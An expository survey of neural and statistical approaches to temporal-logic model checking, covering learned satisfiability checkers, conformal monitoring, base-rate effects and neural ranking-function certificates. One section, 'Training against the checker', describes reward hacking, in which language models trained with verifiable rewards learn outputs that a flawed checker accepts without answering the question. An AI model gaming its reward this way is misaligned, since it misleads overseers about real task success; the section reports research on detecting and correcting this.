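Evaluating a formula exactly on a single run takes so little computation that a network has little to add. Liu (2026), in *Linear-Time Temporal Logic in AI-Based Computational Tree Models*, still trains a graph network to do it. Liu's abstract describes this as an approximation of model checking, but the network receives one finite run and one formula, not a whole system. On simulated grid navigation and a network packet scheduler, Liu reports up to 98.7% agreement with NuSMV, the exact model checker that supplied the labels. Evaluating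 the formula directly on the run would always give the right answer. Liu also compares the network's speed with that of NuSMV, which is designed to search entire systems.

### Can any run satisfy the formula?

In satisfiability checking, the checker receives only a formula, without a system, and decides whether any run could satisfy it. Engineers can use this to catch specifications that contradict themselves, such as (*a* U *b*) ∧ G ¬*b*, which requires *b* to happen and also forbids it.

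*Teaching LTLf Satisfiability Checking to Neural Networks* (Luo, Wan and colleagues, 2022) introduces LTLfNet, a network for the version of LTL that describes finite runs. LTLfNet works up the formula's tree, computing a list of numbers for each part from the lists of its subparts, with a separate learned function for each operator. For "and", it averages the two subparts' lists, because their order makes no difference. For "until", it places the lists side by side, which preserves the order that OCTAL's encoding loses.

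LTLfNet was trained on 16,000 random formulas with fewer than 100 symbols, half of them satisfiable. On new formulas of that size, its accuracy was 99.25%, compared with 83.95% for a Transformer. Its accuracy remained high on formulas of up to 200 symbols, while the Transformer's fell sharply. Balancing the data took some effort because only about 0.4 million of the 50 million random formulas generated were unsatisfiable.

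The results on existing benchmarks are much less impressive than they look. LTLfNet scored 100% on 63 specifications from aviation and 112 patterns from business process management, but all of those formulas are satisfiable, so a program that always answers "satisfiable" would also score 100%. On two larger sets, LTLfNet's accuracy was 89.77% and 54.18%. The F1 score combines precision and recall. If a program always answers "satisfiable" and is right for a share *p* of the formulas, its precision is *p* and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). This gives 0.9461 for *p* = 0.8977 and 0.7028 for *p* = 0.5418, which are exactly the F1 scores that Luo and colleagues report for LTLfNet.

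LTLfNet did no better than that program on any of the four benchmarks, and it recognised almost no unsatisfiable formulas. Luo and colleagues conclude that it generalises strongly, but concede that it did poorly on the set where it scored 54.18%. An exact solver finished that set in 27 seconds, while LTLfNet took 131.

Kreber (2022) trained Transformers to give the same yes-or-no answer for ordinary LTL with infinite runs. Later networks also generated a run to satisfy the formula. Luo, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning to Check LTL Satisfiability and to Generate Traces* that their network, VSCNet, was on average 186 times faster than the exact tool nuXmv on large datasets. The paper's repository, *Learning to SAT-verifiably Check LTL Satisfiability via Differentiable Trace Checking* (2024), gives results for 20,000 random formulas of 100 to 200 symbols, half of them satisfiable.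 VSCNet gave the correct answer for 98.96% of the formulas and a correct run for 9,298 of the 10,000 satisfiable ones.

The run makes only the "satisfiable" verdict safe to use. VSCNet classified 146 unsatisfiable formulas as satisfiable, but an exact check would reject any run it produced for them. It also classified 9,915 formulas as unsatisfiable, and nothing distinguishes the 61 wrong verdicts from the rest. In model checking, a wrong "unsatisfiable" verdict produces a false pass, because a system satisfies a formula when none of its runs satisfies the negated formula.

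### Language models as judges of temporal formulas

General-purpose language models can attempt the same task without special training if someone describes the system in words. *LTLBench* (Tang and Belle, 2024) tested six language models on 2,000 small problems, each with three events and a formula with three operators. The problems were translated into English, and the models had to say whether each formula was true. NuSMV supplied the correct answers, and half of the formulas were true. The best model, a version of Qwen with 72 billion parameters, was right 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 56% of the time. On a second set of problems, with two events and up to nine operators, the accuracy of all six models came close to chance as the formulas grew.

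These scores are a poor guide to current models. The six models date from 2024 or earlier and were prompted to answer "True" or "False" directly, with no room to reason step by step. The answer key may also contain errors. In the sample NuSMV code that Tang and Belle print, an event with two possible successors appears as two branches with the same condition. NuSMV always takes the first branch whose condition holds, so the second successor never occurs in the system it checks, although it can occur according to the English text. If they generated the whole benchmark this way, some of the labels are wrong.

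More recent evidence suggests that formal notation does little to help language models. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) compares stating a temporal constraint in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula added. Across seven patterns and several models, none of the three reliably improved accuracy. The models were, however, very accurate at deciding whether an individual proposition was true. This favours using a language model to decide at each step whether, say, an agent has accessed the data, and an exact procedure to evaluate the formula over the whole run.

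Writing a model or a formula is a different task from checking one. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) introduces Model-Bench, a benchmark in which language models translate Python programs into models that an exact model checker can process. The checker's verdict is correct for the translated model, but it may not hold for the original program if the translation is inaccurate.

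## What do statistical guarantees on a learned checker promise, and when do they lapse?

Accuracy figures for learned checkers all come from finite test sets. A statistical guarantee extends such a figure to cases outside the test set and bounds the risk of being wrong. It holds for cases drawn at random from one particular distribution, which fixes how often each kind of case turns up. A formal specification is stricter because it applies to every behaviour of the system, however rare.

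### Error rates from a finite test

Let *p* be the probability that a checker gives the wrong verdict on a state that comes at random from a distribution *D*. In *n* independent tests on fresh states from *D*, the number of errors follows the binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson method works with that distribution directly instead of approximating it with a normal curve. After *k* errors, the upper bound on *p* is the solution of

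Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *n*. At any higher *p*, a result of *k* errors or fewer would have a probability below α. Setting α to 0.05 gives a bound with 95% confidence.

If the test produces no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = α. With α = 0.05 and 10,000 tests, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.0003. Phan and colleagues, who used Clopper-Pearson intervals in 2018, found ten false passes among 10,000 test states of the nerve cell model, so the bound on the true rate is about 0.0017.

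The 95% applies to the draw of the test sample. If many teams each drew a fresh sample, at least 95% of them would get a bound above the true error rate. The 0.0003 is an upper bound on the probability that the checker is wrong about the next state drawn from *D*. Neither number shows where in the state space the errors are.

A rate of 0.0003 sounds negligible, but it accumulates. If a user consults the checker on 1,000 independent states, the chance of at least one error can be as high as 1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. Getting that chance below 1% would take roughly 300,000 tests without an error. (Consecutive states of a single run are not independent, so errors there would tend to come in clusters.)

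The bound also allows the checker to be wrong on every state in some small region. Suppose one state in 20,000 lies in a region where every state is unsafe but the checker passes them all. A test on 10,000 random states has a 61% chance of including no states from that region. The test then finds no errors there and the bound is still valid, but every pass the checker gives while a controller operates in that region is false.

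Testing each part of the state space separately gives a stronger guarantee. The 2017 experiment divided the state space into 400 regions and tested 10,000 states in each, so its guarantee covers most states in each region rather than just most states overall. This took four million tests per system. With 400 upper bounds on the error rate, each at 95% confidence, about 20 could be too low by chance. Dividing α by 400 gives 95% confidence in all the bounds together, but it raises the bound for a region where no errors were found from 0.0003 to 0.0009. The guarantee still does not cover every state, and no finite number of tests would make it do so.

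### Tests that stop early

A Clopper-Pearson bound assumes a number of tests fixed in advance, so it becomes invalid if an engineer keeps adding test states until the bound looks good enough. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows early stopping because its error probabilities account for the repeated looks at the data.

The test compares two hypotheses about the error rate. Phan and colleagues wanted to certify that false passes make up at most 0.2% of all samples. They left a gap of 0.1 percentage points on each side of the target, so the test had to choose between a rate of at most 0.1% and a rate of at least 0.3%. After *m* samples with *d* false passes, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

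Λ = (0.003 / 0.001)ᵈ × (0.997 / 0.999)ᵐ⁻ᵈ.

Testing stops with the verdict "certified" when Λ falls to 0.01/0.99 and "not certified" when it rises to 0.99/0.01. These limits keep the probability of wrongly reaching either verdict at about 1%.

Every clean sample lowers Λ slightly, and a run with no false passes reaches the lower limit after 2,293 samples. Each false pass triples Λ, which takes about 550 more clean samples to undo. The published sample counts fit this pattern. Successful tests most often took 2,300 samples, and others took 2,900 or 3,400.

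Phan and colleagues ran 48 such tests, on six types of classifier and four of their systems. They left out the fuel controller and the helicopter, which needed more training data. Only three tests needed more than 10,000 samples. The network with three hidden layers described earlier was the only classifier certified for both accuracy (at least 99.7%) and false passes on all four systems.

This kind of certificate guarantees slightly less than its label suggests. If the true rate is between 0.1% and 0.3%, the test may pass or fail, so a pass is strong evidence only against rates of 0.3% or more. The test states were also chosen to be half safe and half unsafe, so a rate of 0.3% of all samples is 0.6% of the unsafe ones. The rate applies to that artificial mixture, and a working system may encounter a different one.

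### Conformal prediction

Both methods above give one error rate for the whole checker. A monitor on a running system would be more useful if it also flagged doubtful individual verdicts. Luca Bortolussi, Francesca Cairoli, Nicola Paoletti and colleagues developed neural predictive monitoring to do this. A network predicts whether a violation lies ahead, as in the state classifiers of Phan and colleagues. Conformal prediction then replaces the single verdict with a set that may contain "satisfied", "violated", both or neither.

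Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, give the procedure:

1. Set aside a calibration set of *n* labelled states that the network does not see in training.
2. Score each calibration state by 1 − *f*, where *f* is the likelihood that the network assigns to the true verdict. A high score means that the network did badly.
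3. For a new state, compute the same score for each possible verdict *t*, as if *t* were true. Count the calibration scores that are at least as high, and call the number *c*. The p-value of *t* is (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 1). (The published version breaks ties at random.)
4. Output every verdict whose p-value exceeds a chosen error level ε.

Suppose there are 999 calibration states and ε is 0.05. For one new state, the network gives "satisfied" a likelihood of 0.97, so the scores are 0.03 for "satisfied" and 0.97 for "violated". If 399 calibration scores are at least 0.03 and only four are at least 0.97, the p-values are 0.4 and 0.005. Only the first exceeds ε, so the output is "satisfied" alone. For another state, the network gives "satisfied" a likelihood of 0.6, so the scores are 0.4 and 0.6. If 69 calibration scores are at least 0.4 and 54 are at least 0.6, the p-values are 0.07 and 0.055. Both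 exceed ε, so the output includes both verdicts and is inconclusive.

The guarantee is that the set contains the true verdict with probability at least 1 − ε. It holds if the new state comes from the same distribution as the calibration states, because the score of its true verdict is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking and lands among the worst 50 only 5% of the time. The guarantee holds however bad the network is, but a bad network's sets will mostly contain both verdicts and be useless.

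The 95% is an average over all states, including those where the set contains both verdicts and so cannot be wrong. If 60% of the sets contain both, all the errors fall on the other 40%, and the error rate among the definite verdicts can reach 5/40, or 12.5%. The average also covers safe and unsafe states together. If only 2% of states lead to a violation, the sets could omit "violated" for every one of them and still contain the correct verdict 98% of the time. Cairoli and colleagues therefore describe a label-conditional variant, which compares a verdict's score only with those of calibration states that have that verdict. The error level then holds separately for states that satisfy the specification and for states that violate it.

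The same method works for a network that predicts a margin, such as the smallest distance a vehicle will keep from an obstacle. If 95% of the calibration errors are below half a metre and the network predicts 1.2 metres, the interval runs from 0.7 to 1.7 metres, and every distance in it satisfies the specification. In the basic version, the interval has the same width for every state, but refinements make it wider where prediction is harder.

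### Rejecting doubtful verdicts

The method also uses the p-values to decide which verdicts to reject. Credibility is the p-value of the network's verdict, and confidence is one minus the p-value of the other verdict. The first state in the example has a credibility of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.995, and the second has 0.07 and 0.945. Low values of either suggest an error. The method trains a second, small classifier on another labelled set to learn which pairs of values tend to go with wrong verdicts. Because this rejection rule is itself learned, the conformal guarantee does not cover it.

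Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, tested the method on six hybrid systems with a monitor that receives only noisy, incomplete measurements. Accuracy was above 99% for most of the systems, and the rejection rule caught close to 100% of the errors for most of them. A version of the monitor that first reconstructed the system's states with a separate network tended to do better than one that predicted the verdict directly from the measurements.

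A deployed monitor receives successive measurements from the same run. Neighbouring states resemble each other, which breaks the symmetry that the guarantee needs, and Cairoli and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee no longer applies. In their experiments, the prediction sets still contained the true verdict about as often as intended. This is encouraging for the six systems they tested, but it does not restore the guarantee.

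### What a "satisfied" verdict is worth

Someone who has just received the verdict "satisfied" wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That depends on the base rate, the share of systems that satisfy their specification in the first place. Let π be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of violating systems that the checker passes. The precision, which is the share of "satisfied" verdicts that are correct, is

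π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

On random formulas, OCTAL had a recall of 67.5% and an *f* of 11.6%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 systems at various base rates, including the 50% used in the original test.

| Systems that satisfy their specification | Correct passes | False passes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | 608 | 12 | 98% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 338 | 58 | 85% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 68 | 104 | 39% |
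| 10 of 1,000 | 7 | 115 | 6% |

If only one system in ten satisfies its specification, most of the systems that pass are faulty, even though the checker's error rates have not changed. To reach a precision of 95% at that base rate, the false-pass rate *f* would have to fall from 11.6% to about 0.4%. The label-conditional guarantee limits *f* but not the base rate, so it cannot guarantee a given precision. A design that passes is therefore more likely to be correct if experienced engineers produced it than if a program generated it at random.

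### When the distribution shifts

In the table, only the mix of good and bad systems changes. Often the kind of case changes too, and then recall and *f* are no longer reliable either. The cruise control's extra errors on the states it tends to visit are an example.

When the distribution of states shifts, the checker's error rate can grow at most *w*-fold if the new distribution produces no state more than *w* times as often as the old one. With an error bound of 0.0003 and a *w* of 100, up to 3% of verdicts could be wrong. If the new distribution includes states that the old one never produced, no such limit exists.

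Conformal prediction can correct for a known distribution shift. Cairoli and colleagues describe extensions that weight each calibration state by how likely it is under the new distribution relative to the old one. This requires knowing or estimating the weights, and no weighting can compensate for kinds of states missing from the calibration set.

### Trying again until something passes

Using the checker can also shift the distribution. Suppose a program proposes controllers for a robot, a learned checker examines each one, and the engineer installs the first that passes. The candidates may well come from the distribution on which the engineer tested the checker, but the installed controller comes from a different one because the checker selected it.

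If no candidate is correct, the search can end only when the checker wrongly passes one. Suppose each new candidate has an independent 0.0003 chance of a false pass, a rate that 10,000 clean tests could not exclude. After 10,000 candidates, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰,⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. The original bound comes from the same calculation, solved for the error rate instead of the probability.

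When some candidates are correct, the precision formula applies again, with π now the share of correct candidates. More attempts raise the chance that some candidate passes, but not the chance that a passing candidate is correct, because the formula does not depend on the number of attempts.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on language models that write short programs. Their checkers were the unit tests of two standard benchmarks, which are not learned, but the argument applies to any checker with a false-pass rate above zero. The researchers generated at least 200 solutions per task on one benchmark and 50 on the other, then ran much larger hidden test suites on those that had passed. The weaker a model was at the task, the larger the share of its passing solutions that turned out to be wrong. For several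 weak models, even the solutions that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could close the gap.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalized false passes. A correct solution earned 1 point, a false pass lost between 0 and 8 points, and giving up scored 0. If a passing solution is correct with probability *q* and the penalty for a false pass is *c*, accepting it is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 80% for a penalty of 4. Tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be the hard ones, where *q* is lowest. The best number of attempts was therefore finite even with free computing. It was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

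The models in these experiments date from 2024 and earlier. A stronger model has a higher *π* and so fewer false passes, but the formula stays the same. The ceiling on accuracy rises with a better generator but not with more attempts from the same one.

### Training against the checker

Resampling hits the checker's errors only by chance, but training can steer a model towards them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard method for improving language models' reasoning, an automated checker marks each answer and the mark serves as the reward. If some kind of wrong answer passes, training makes the model produce it more often. The reward then rises while performance on the real task stalls or falls, a failure known as reward hacking. The false-pass rate measured before training no longer applies to the trained model, because training has shifted the model's answers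 towards the cases that the checker gets wrong.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers for mathematical answers, first on fixed test sets and then as the source of reward. Hand-written rules that compare an answer with the known solution were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, mostly because of unusual formatting. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck the answers the rules rejected. Fine-tuning the model for this task raised its average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on the fixed tests.

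In training, the order reversed. With the rules alone, the trained model's best average over six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0. Adding the original language model as a checker raised it to 57.3, while adding the fine-tuned one raised it only to 55.6. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o mark samples of the answers throughout training as a stand-in for the truth. GPT-4o is also a learned judge, but it agreed closely with human markers on 1,000 examples. After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned checker rose sharply but GPT-4o's marks did not, and GPT-4o's marks later fell steeply. The model had learned to produce outputs that the checker accepted even though they did not answer the question.

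A different type of checker, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, held up. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's for the whole run. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading answers more opportunity to influence the verdict. But they also found that the original, untuned language model, which had caused no trouble as a checker in training, accepted many deliberately misleading answers in direct tests. Their explanation is that the model being trained was too weak to find this flaw. If so, a checker's surviving one training run shows only that this particular model did not learn to fool it.

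Most studies of reward hacking have to infer it from separate benchmarks, because nobody knows the true reward for each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses written policies that a computer can execute, so an exact program can mark both the decision and the reasons for it. The study compares this marking with seven degraded versions that each corrupt one stage, including a checker that looks only at outcomes, one that applies an outdated policy and one that delegates to a language model. Rewards for outcomes alone reached their ceiling within a few steps, after which the model had nothing left to learn from.

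### Guarantees that survive retries

Learning theory offers a way to state what an ordinary guarantee lacks. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study checkers for step-by-step solutions, where the checker either accepts every step or points to the first faulty one. In the simplest setting, the learner receives labelled solutions from a fixed distribution and picks any checker, out of a finite class *H*, that makes no mistake on them. A checker with an error rate above ε survives *m* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Adding this up over the whole class shows that

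*m* = (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough for an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ.

This guarantee fails as soon as the checker gives feedback. A solver told which step is faulty will change that step and resubmit, and the revised solution no longer comes from the original distribution. Balcan and colleagues observe that the feedback itself may cause this shift.

A "trustable" checker is therefore defined as one that, for most problems, accepts no faulty solution at all. The guarantee may fail on some problems, but where it holds, it covers every solution that anyone could submit. Retrying does no harm on those problems, because no search can find a faulty solution that the checker would accept.

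The amount of data such a checker needs depends on what a teacher can supply. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the teacher lists them all, any departure from the list counts as a labelled mistake, and the formula above holds unchanged with *m* counting problems. With a million checkers in the class, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 168 problems. If there are many correct solutions and the teacher shows one at random per problem, the learner has to be more cautious and accept a solution only when every checker still consistent with the data accepts it. It then never accepts a faulty solution, but the number of problems needed grows in proportion to |*H*|. Under the proof's bound, the same million checkers require about 69 million problems if the learner may reject a tenth of the correct solutions.

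For neural networks, only the logarithmic formula gives a feasible number of problems. The nerve cell network has 261 weights and biases, which at 32 bits each allow 2⁸³⁵² different networks. For that many networks, the logarithmic formula gives about 58,000 problems, and the linear one gives a number with more than 2,500 digits. Some classes with a special structure avoid the linear growth.

All these results assume that the class contains a perfect checker and that the learner can find one consistent with the data. The guarantee also depends on where the problems come from, so someone who can choose the problem as well as the solution can pick a problem it doesn't cover. The checker counts as correct only solutions of the kind the teacher gives, so it may reject a valid but unfamiliar one.

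### Ways to restore a guarantee

The simplest precaution is to let the checker abstain when its confidence is low. A monitor can then switch the system to a simple backup controller, and a checker with more time can pass the case to an exact tool. Abstention works well against random errors, because most of them lie near the border between safe and unsafe states, where the network's confidence tends to be low. It works less well when a search uses the checker to select candidates, because a search that discards every low-confidence candidate ends with one that the checker misjudges with high confidence.

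Retraining on errors also helps. In the 2021 experiments, Cairoli and colleagues added labelled examples of the states where the monitor was least certain, and both its accuracy and its conformal sets improved. But a learner that trains against the checker can adapt to the retrained version as it did to the old one. Retraining also produces a new checker, to which the old one's bounds do not apply.

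Fresh test data can make a bound valid again. The test states must come from the candidates that the checker faces now, after any selection or training, and nobody may have used them to choose or adjust the checker. In the simplest case, a correction can account for reused test data. If a team tests 20 checkers on the same 10,000 states and keeps one with no errors, dividing α by 20 corrects for the selection and raises the bound on the error rate from 0.0003 to 0.0006. If the team repeatedly adjusts a checker after looking at its test errors, this correction no longer works and the team needs new data.

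Exact spot checks estimate the quantity that users care about, the share of the learned checker's passes that are false. An engineer runs an exact tool on a random sample of the candidates that passed. If a sample of 300 contains no violation, then at most 1% of all passes are false, with 95% confidence, whatever the base rate and however the candidates arose. Spot checks can also reveal a sudden change. If a learner finds a weakness in the checker and half of the learner's passed candidates become false passes, ten random checks of those candidates will miss the problem only about once in a thousand times.

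The exact results can also be used to correct the training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses when training raises the checker's reward while lowering correctness, and tests a correction based on audits. The correction reduced reward hacking and increased correctness in a simple decision problem. It also reversed the decline in a language model whose correctness was falling as its reward rose.

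Spot checks need an exact tool that can finish on every sampled case. If the tool times out on the largest systems and the engineer leaves those out, the 1% figure applies only to systems small enough for the exact tool, where a learned checker is least needed.

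## Can a network propose a proof that an exact procedure then checks?

If a network proposes a proof and an exact procedure confirms it, the verdict is correct however the network arrived at the proof. Unlike a bound on a learned checker's error rate, this guarantee does not depend on where the cases come from.

The proofs in this section are certificates, which are functions over the states of a system. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) divides the approach into a proof rule, which lists the conditions for a type of specification, and a certificate that meets them. Certificates are older than neural networks. To prove that a system settles at an equilibrium, control engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that keeps decreasing as the system moves, usually constructing it by hand.

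### Ranking functions

A ranking function gives every state of a program a value that falls as the program runs but cannot fall forever, so the program must stop. *Neural Termination Analysis* (Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert, 2021) trained networks to serve as ranking functions for ordinary programs. Circuits and controllers are meant to run indefinitely, so the 2024 method of Giacobbe and colleagues proves that something other than the system's run must end.

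In the product of the system with the Büchi automaton for the negated formula, every run must eventually stop visiting accepting states. The ranking function *V* assigns a number to each pair of a system state *s* and an automaton state *q*. On every transition from (*s*, *q*) to (*s′*, *q′*), it must meet two conditions:

- *V*(*s*, *q*) ≥ *V*(*s′*, *q′*), so the value never rises.
- *V*(*s*, *q*) > *V*(*s′*, *q′*) if *q* is accepting, so the value falls whenever the run leaves an accepting state.

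If the values are whole numbers with a minimum, they can fall only finitely many times, so no run can pass through accepting states infinitely often. This means that no run satisfies the negated formula, and the system therefore satisfies the specification.

The counter that runs 3, 2, 1, 0 and resets to 3 has a simple ranking function for G F zero. The function can be the counter's value in the accepting state *q₁* and a constant in the starting state *q₀*.

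| Counter shows | *V* in *q₀* | *V* in *q₁* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

In *q₁*, every transition lowers the value by one. Transitions within *q₀* leave it at 3, and a move from *q₀* to *q₁* lowers it to 2 or less. The reset from 0 to 3 would raise the value in *q₁*, but the automaton has no move from *q₁* on a zero, so the product omits this transition.

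The same proof works for a 32-bit counter if the constant equals the counter's highest value. The number of states grows to about four billion, but the ranking function is still a single short formula.

### Training and checking

Training needs no oracle, because the two conditions already define what the network should learn. Giacobbe and colleagues start the system and the automaton in random states, simulate them together with random inputs, and store every transition as (*r*, *q*, *r′*, *q′*), where *r* holds the values of the circuit's registers. The network has separate weights for each automaton state. Its loss on a stored transition is

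max(0, *V*(*r′*, *q′*) − *V*(*r*, *q*) + *ε* · 1_F(*q*)),

where 1_F(*q*) is 1 if *q* is accepting and 0 otherwise, and *ε* is a small positive margin. In most machine learning a small remaining loss is acceptable. Here the loss has to reach exactly zero, because otherwise the network fails to meet the training target on some stored transition.

Zero loss covers only the sampled transitions. To cover the others, Giacobbe and colleagues round the network's weights so that it uses only integer arithmetic, then translate the network, the circuit and the automaton into one logical formula. A satisfiability solver searches for any transition on which

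*V*(*r*, *q*) − 1_F(*q*) < *V*(*r′*, *q′*).

For integers, this inequality holds exactly when the transition breaks one of the two conditions. The solver must consider every state but only one step from each, so it never has to follow a run. If no transition breaks either condition, the proof is complete. If the solver finds one that does, the program adds it to the training data and trains the network again.

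Suppose training gives the pair (1, *q₁*) a value of 2 instead of 1. The solver returns the transition from (2, *q₁*) to (1, *q₁*), because the value should fall but stays at 2 (2 − 1 < 2). Every other transition still meets its condition. Once this transition is in the data, its loss is *ε*, and further training has to separate the two values.

This counterexample shows that the certificate is wrong, but the counter still satisfies G F zero. With the faulty counter that can stay at 1 forever, the solver would return the transition from (1, *q₁*) to itself. Retraining cannot repair that, because the value the network assigns to this state would have to be smaller than itself. But in a large circuit, an engineer who sees only that the loss has stopped falling cannot tell whether the system is faulty or the training is stuck.

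### Why a bad network cannot cause a false pass

The solver's check does not depend on how the training went. Too few samples, skewed samples or careless rounding may produce a function that breaks a condition, but the solver then rejects it, and the user loses only time.

For the same reason, retries do not weaken the guarantee here, although they do with a learned checker. However many bad certificates the network proposes, a false pass would require a bug in the solver or in the programs that translate the circuit and the formula.

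### Results on hardware designs

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 liveness tasks. The tasks came from ten common hardware designs, such as a display controller and a serial transmitter, in a range of sizes. Every tool had five hours per task.

| Tool | Tasks solved, of 194 |
|---|---|
| Neural ranking functions | 180 |
| Commercial tool X (name withheld) | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC | 57 |

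A second commercial tool solved none. The neural method needed less than eight minutes per task to solve as many tasks as nuXmv solved in five hours. Training generally took less than five minutes, and on 97% of tasks it took less time than the solver's check. Only four tasks needed retraining on a counterexample.

The neural method was faster than tool X on 75% of tasks, but its running time grew more steeply with design size. On the largest thermocouple task, it took 13,042 seconds, compared with 786 for tool X. On the serial transmitter, which does no arithmetic on its data register, the other tools finished almost immediately, while the neural method took up to a few minutes.

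The size of the network also affected how many tasks were solved. The standard network, with hidden layers of eight and five neurons, solved 93% of the tasks. A smaller network with layers of five and three solved 63%, and a larger one with layers of fifteen and eight solved 74%. A larger network can represent more functions, but it gives the solver a larger formula to check. The larger network was slower than the standard one on 97% of the tasks it completed.

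All ten tasks for a VGA display controller failed because training stopped at a loss above zero. A single network that took the automaton state as an extra input solved nine of those ten, but only 39% of all tasks.

### Inductive invariants

The 2024 conditions apply to every state, even those the system never reaches. Suppose the counter is in a three-bit register, which can also hold the values 4 to 7. From 4, 5 and 6 it counts down as usual, but at 7 it stays at 7. A counter that starts at 3 never reaches 7, so it still satisfies G F zero. But the pair (7, *q₁*) has a transition to itself, so no ranking function can meet the conditions everywhere.

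An inductive invariant can exclude such states. It is a set *I* of states that meets two conditions:

- Every initial state is in *I*.
- Every transition from a state in *I* leads to a state in *I*.

By induction, every reachable state is then in *I*. For the three-bit counter, the values up to 3 form an inductive invariant, so the ranking function has to meet its conditions only on those values.

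Inductive invariants also prove safety properties. If the property holds throughout *I*, no reachable state can violate it. But a true property may not be inductive itself. The three-bit counter never shows 5, but the state 6 satisfies "not 5" and its next state is 5. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines such a state as a counterexample to induction. The counter never reaches 6, so this is not a bug, but "not 5" is too weak to serve as its own proof. The stronger statement "at most 3" is inductive and implies "not 5".

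### One network for safety and liveness

*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) combines the invariant and the ranking function in one network. A pair belongs to the invariant if the network's value for it is at most a threshold κ. The proof then needs only two conditions. Every initial pair must have a value of at most κ. On every transition from a pair inside the invariant, the value must not rise, and it must fall by at least one if the automaton state is accepting. Since the value never rises, a run that starts inside the invariant stays there.

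For the three-bit counter, κ can be 3. In *q₁*, *V* is again the counter's value, which excludes counter values 4 to 7. In *q₀*, *V* is 3 when the counter is at most 3, and 4 when it is higher.

For a pure safety property, once a run has broken the property, the automaton can stay in an accepting state forever. The value would then have to fall forever, which is impossible, so a valid certificate has to exclude every such pair from the invariant.

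The network adds up linear functions of the registers, and a small subnetwork switches each function on or off. The three-bit counter needs such a switch. In *q₀*, the counter cycles through 3, 2, 1 and 0, so a function that never rises must have the same value at all four. A linear function that does so is constant everywhere, so the invariant would include 7. The method starts with one linear function per automaton state and adds neurons only when those fail. Linear functions alone solved 48% of the test tasks, and the full method solved 87%.

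Learning and checking alternate, starting with no data at all:

1. A constraint solver looks for integer weights that meet the conditions on every example collected so far.
2. A satisfiability solver checks the resulting network on all states and transitions.
3. If it finds violations, they become new examples and the loop repeats. If it finds none, the proof is complete.

The constraint solver replaces gradient descent, so training can no longer stop at a poor local minimum. In principle, the solver either finds suitable weights or proves that a network of that size has none, in which case the program enlarges the network. Starting with random samples brought almost no improvement. Gurobi, the solver used in the main experiments, failed on 13% of tasks. Only two failures were timeouts, and the other causes included memory faults and numerical mismatches. Another solver, Z3, completed 96%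 of the tasks but was seven times slower on average.

The 2025 tests covered 634 tasks from eleven designs, again with five hours for each.

| Type of property | Tasks | 2025 method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 | not applicable |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 | 172 |
| Safety and liveness | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 | not applicable |

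Across all three task types, the 2025 method solved 554 tasks and nuXmv solved 540. The difference in speed was much larger. With seven seconds per liveness task, the 2025 method solved as many as nuXmv did with five hours. On 18% of the tasks that combine safety and liveness, every other tool ran out of time. Safety tasks were mostly easy for all the tools.

The 2025 tests also weaken the 2024 result. On the 194 liveness tasks carried over from 2024, nuXmv solved 172, up from 117, and the 2024 neural method also solved 172, down from 180. The 2025 method solved 178. A newer version of nuXmv and a different machine may explain part of the change. The 2025 tests included no commercial tools, so they left out tool X, which had come closest to the neural method in 2024. For pure liveness, the evidence that neural certificates save time is much stronger than the evidence that they solve more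 tasks.

The newer method solved none of the 16 liveness tasks for a load-store unit, while the 2024 method solved 15. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the designs they tested as textbook-level and caution that the results may not carry over to other workloads.

### Language models as a source of invariants

An exact check works the same way whether a small trained network or a large language model proposed the proof. In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025) gave language models a circuit's source code and a safety property and asked for lemmas, auxiliary statements that would make the property inductive. A satisfiability solver then tested whether the property and some of the lemmas together formed an inductive invariant.

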